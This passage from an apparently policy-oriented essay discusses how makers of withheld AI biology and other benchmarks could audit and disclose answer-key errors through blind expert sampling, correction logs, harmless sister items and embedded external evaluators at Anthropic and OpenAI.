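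Stump and colleagues were trying to repair a test rather than measure its error rate, so they did not have specialists solve a random sample of questions blind. They also published all their questions. A team that withholds its biology test could still require written solutions with evidence for each statement. An AI review would be harder to arrange, because the team would have to send hazardous questions to an AI company or run an open model on its own computers, and the model might refuse to help, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions.

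Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out a blind check in *HEART-Bench*, a test of personality rather than science. The test has 673 multiple-choice questions about which response best fits a fictional character in a given situation. Four experts who had not helped build the test audited 176 questions, two from each combination of 11 characters and 8 stages of life. Three of them answered without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two chose it on the remaining 19. The fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every key.

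Finding no errors in 176 of the 673 questions is still consistent with about nine errors in the whole test. The fourth expert's verdicts are also weaker evidence than the blind answers, because this expert could see the key and only had to confirm that it was usable. An adjudicator can avoid this bias by first seeing the competing answers without knowing which one is the key.

Peng and colleagues also had an AI model check all 673 questions with the key visible, and it found no errors. The same model had picked the questions' wrong answer options. The experts who worked without seeing the key produced 19 disagreements that could be investigated.

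Their design suits a confidential audit because the published table of results contains no test content, only the sample size and the numbers of agreements, disagreements and changed keys. A biology test could be sampled in the same way, with a few questions from each subfield and each writer, so that a cluster of errors in one subfield or one writer's questions would be less likely to be missed.

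### What test makers could publish

| What to publish | What it shows | What it leaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate and estimated ceiling | How far wrong keys can lower scores | No question content | The audit |
| Scores with and without disputed items | Whether a conclusion depends on the disputes | Almost nothing | Little, if the developer saved the model's answers |
| Correction log without content | Which faults the makers repaired and which scores changed | The number and type of faults | Staff time, and sometimes new model runs |
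| Harmless sister items from the same writers | How reliable the writing and checking process is | The test's format and style | Writing and checking a second set |
| Retired items | The quality of keys that were really in use | The questions themselves, so only harmless ones qualify | A review for hazards |

An error rate reveals less than the overall scores, which the Frontier Model Forum already places in its public tier. But readers have to trust whoever measured it. Naming the auditors and publishing their rules in advance would help. The test's makers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited version, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Readers could then tell whether a later safety report used the same version, which they currently can't do for the Virology Capabilities Test.

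If auditors report scores with and without the disputed items, readers can see whether the disputes matter for a decision. For example, a model might match 60 of 100 keys, including 2 of 12 disputed ones. Without the disputed items, its score rises from 60% to 66% (58 of 88). That change matters to a company with a threshold of 65%, but not to one with a threshold of 50% or 80%. The auditors must choose the disputed items without looking at that model's answers, because removing questions that a model failed raises its score even if every key is right.

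Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes a correction log for private questions. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems from the hardest tier. One fault was in the marking program, so Epoch regraded the answers it had saved. The other was in the problem's wording, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. The log lists the test's new version number and the models that solved each problem after the fix, but includes nothing about the problems' content.

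The private part of that tier had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch's rule for choosing which models to rerun may have left a few weaker ones with slightly low scores, but readers can see that risk because the rule is in the log. The log entry for the much larger revision in June 2026 gives only the numbers of corrected and removed problems, so readers cannot tell wrong keys from unclear wording. Labelling each fault by type, as Zhai and colleagues did, would fix this.

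Sister items would let anyone repeat the audit, which none of the other options allows for a test whose live questions are all hazardous. But writers may take more care with questions they know the public will see. The test makers could reduce this problem by commissioning harmless and hazardous questions together and, after the checks, choosing at random which harmless ones to release.

They would also need to release a fair number of questions. The January log records a mistake in the wording of one of FrontierMath's twelve public problems. Even if those twelve were a random sample, one faulty problem would be compatible with an error rate in the full set of anywhere from under 1% to 38%.

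Retired questions come from the real test, but makers rarely choose them at random. If they remove questions because somebody doubted the key, the retired set will show a higher rate of key errors than the live test, and if they remove questions because every model now matches the key, it will show a lower one. Readers could allow for this if makers briefly stated why they removed each question.

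### Whether assessors inside AI companies could check the keys

Some outsiders now work inside the companies that use these tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and can work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

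METR does not appear to have publicly reported checking the answer keys of a biology test. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Similar terms would suit an audit of answer keys, whose main result is the percentage of keys that are wrong.

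Anthropic also lists SecureBio among its evaluators. SecureBio has the right expertise, but it makes several of the main withheld tests, so it would be auditing its own answer keys. As Anthropic says, evaluators need to be independent of the company they assess, but to audit answer keys they also need to be independent of the test's makers. Because SecureBio owns those tests, METR would need its agreement to audit them, even with access to Anthropic.

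OpenAI's current outside assessors have a different task. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

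Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's private tests, the work closest to an audit of answer keys. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will review selected tests of behaviour such as deception and manipulation, along with transcripts of earlier runs, but the plan does not include biology.

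The terms would mostly work for biology too. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would cause problems. The ban would not cover an answer key's error rate, which describes the test, but it would cover an internal model's scores with and without disputed items.

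OpenAI could extend such a visit to the biology tests it helped write, including TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge set. The assessors would have to bring in biologists, since people who study deception in AI models are unlikely to know why a virology experiment failed. In EconoTimes's report on the METR arrangement, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

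Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation. The cost of 150 hours of specialists' time is very small compared with that budget.
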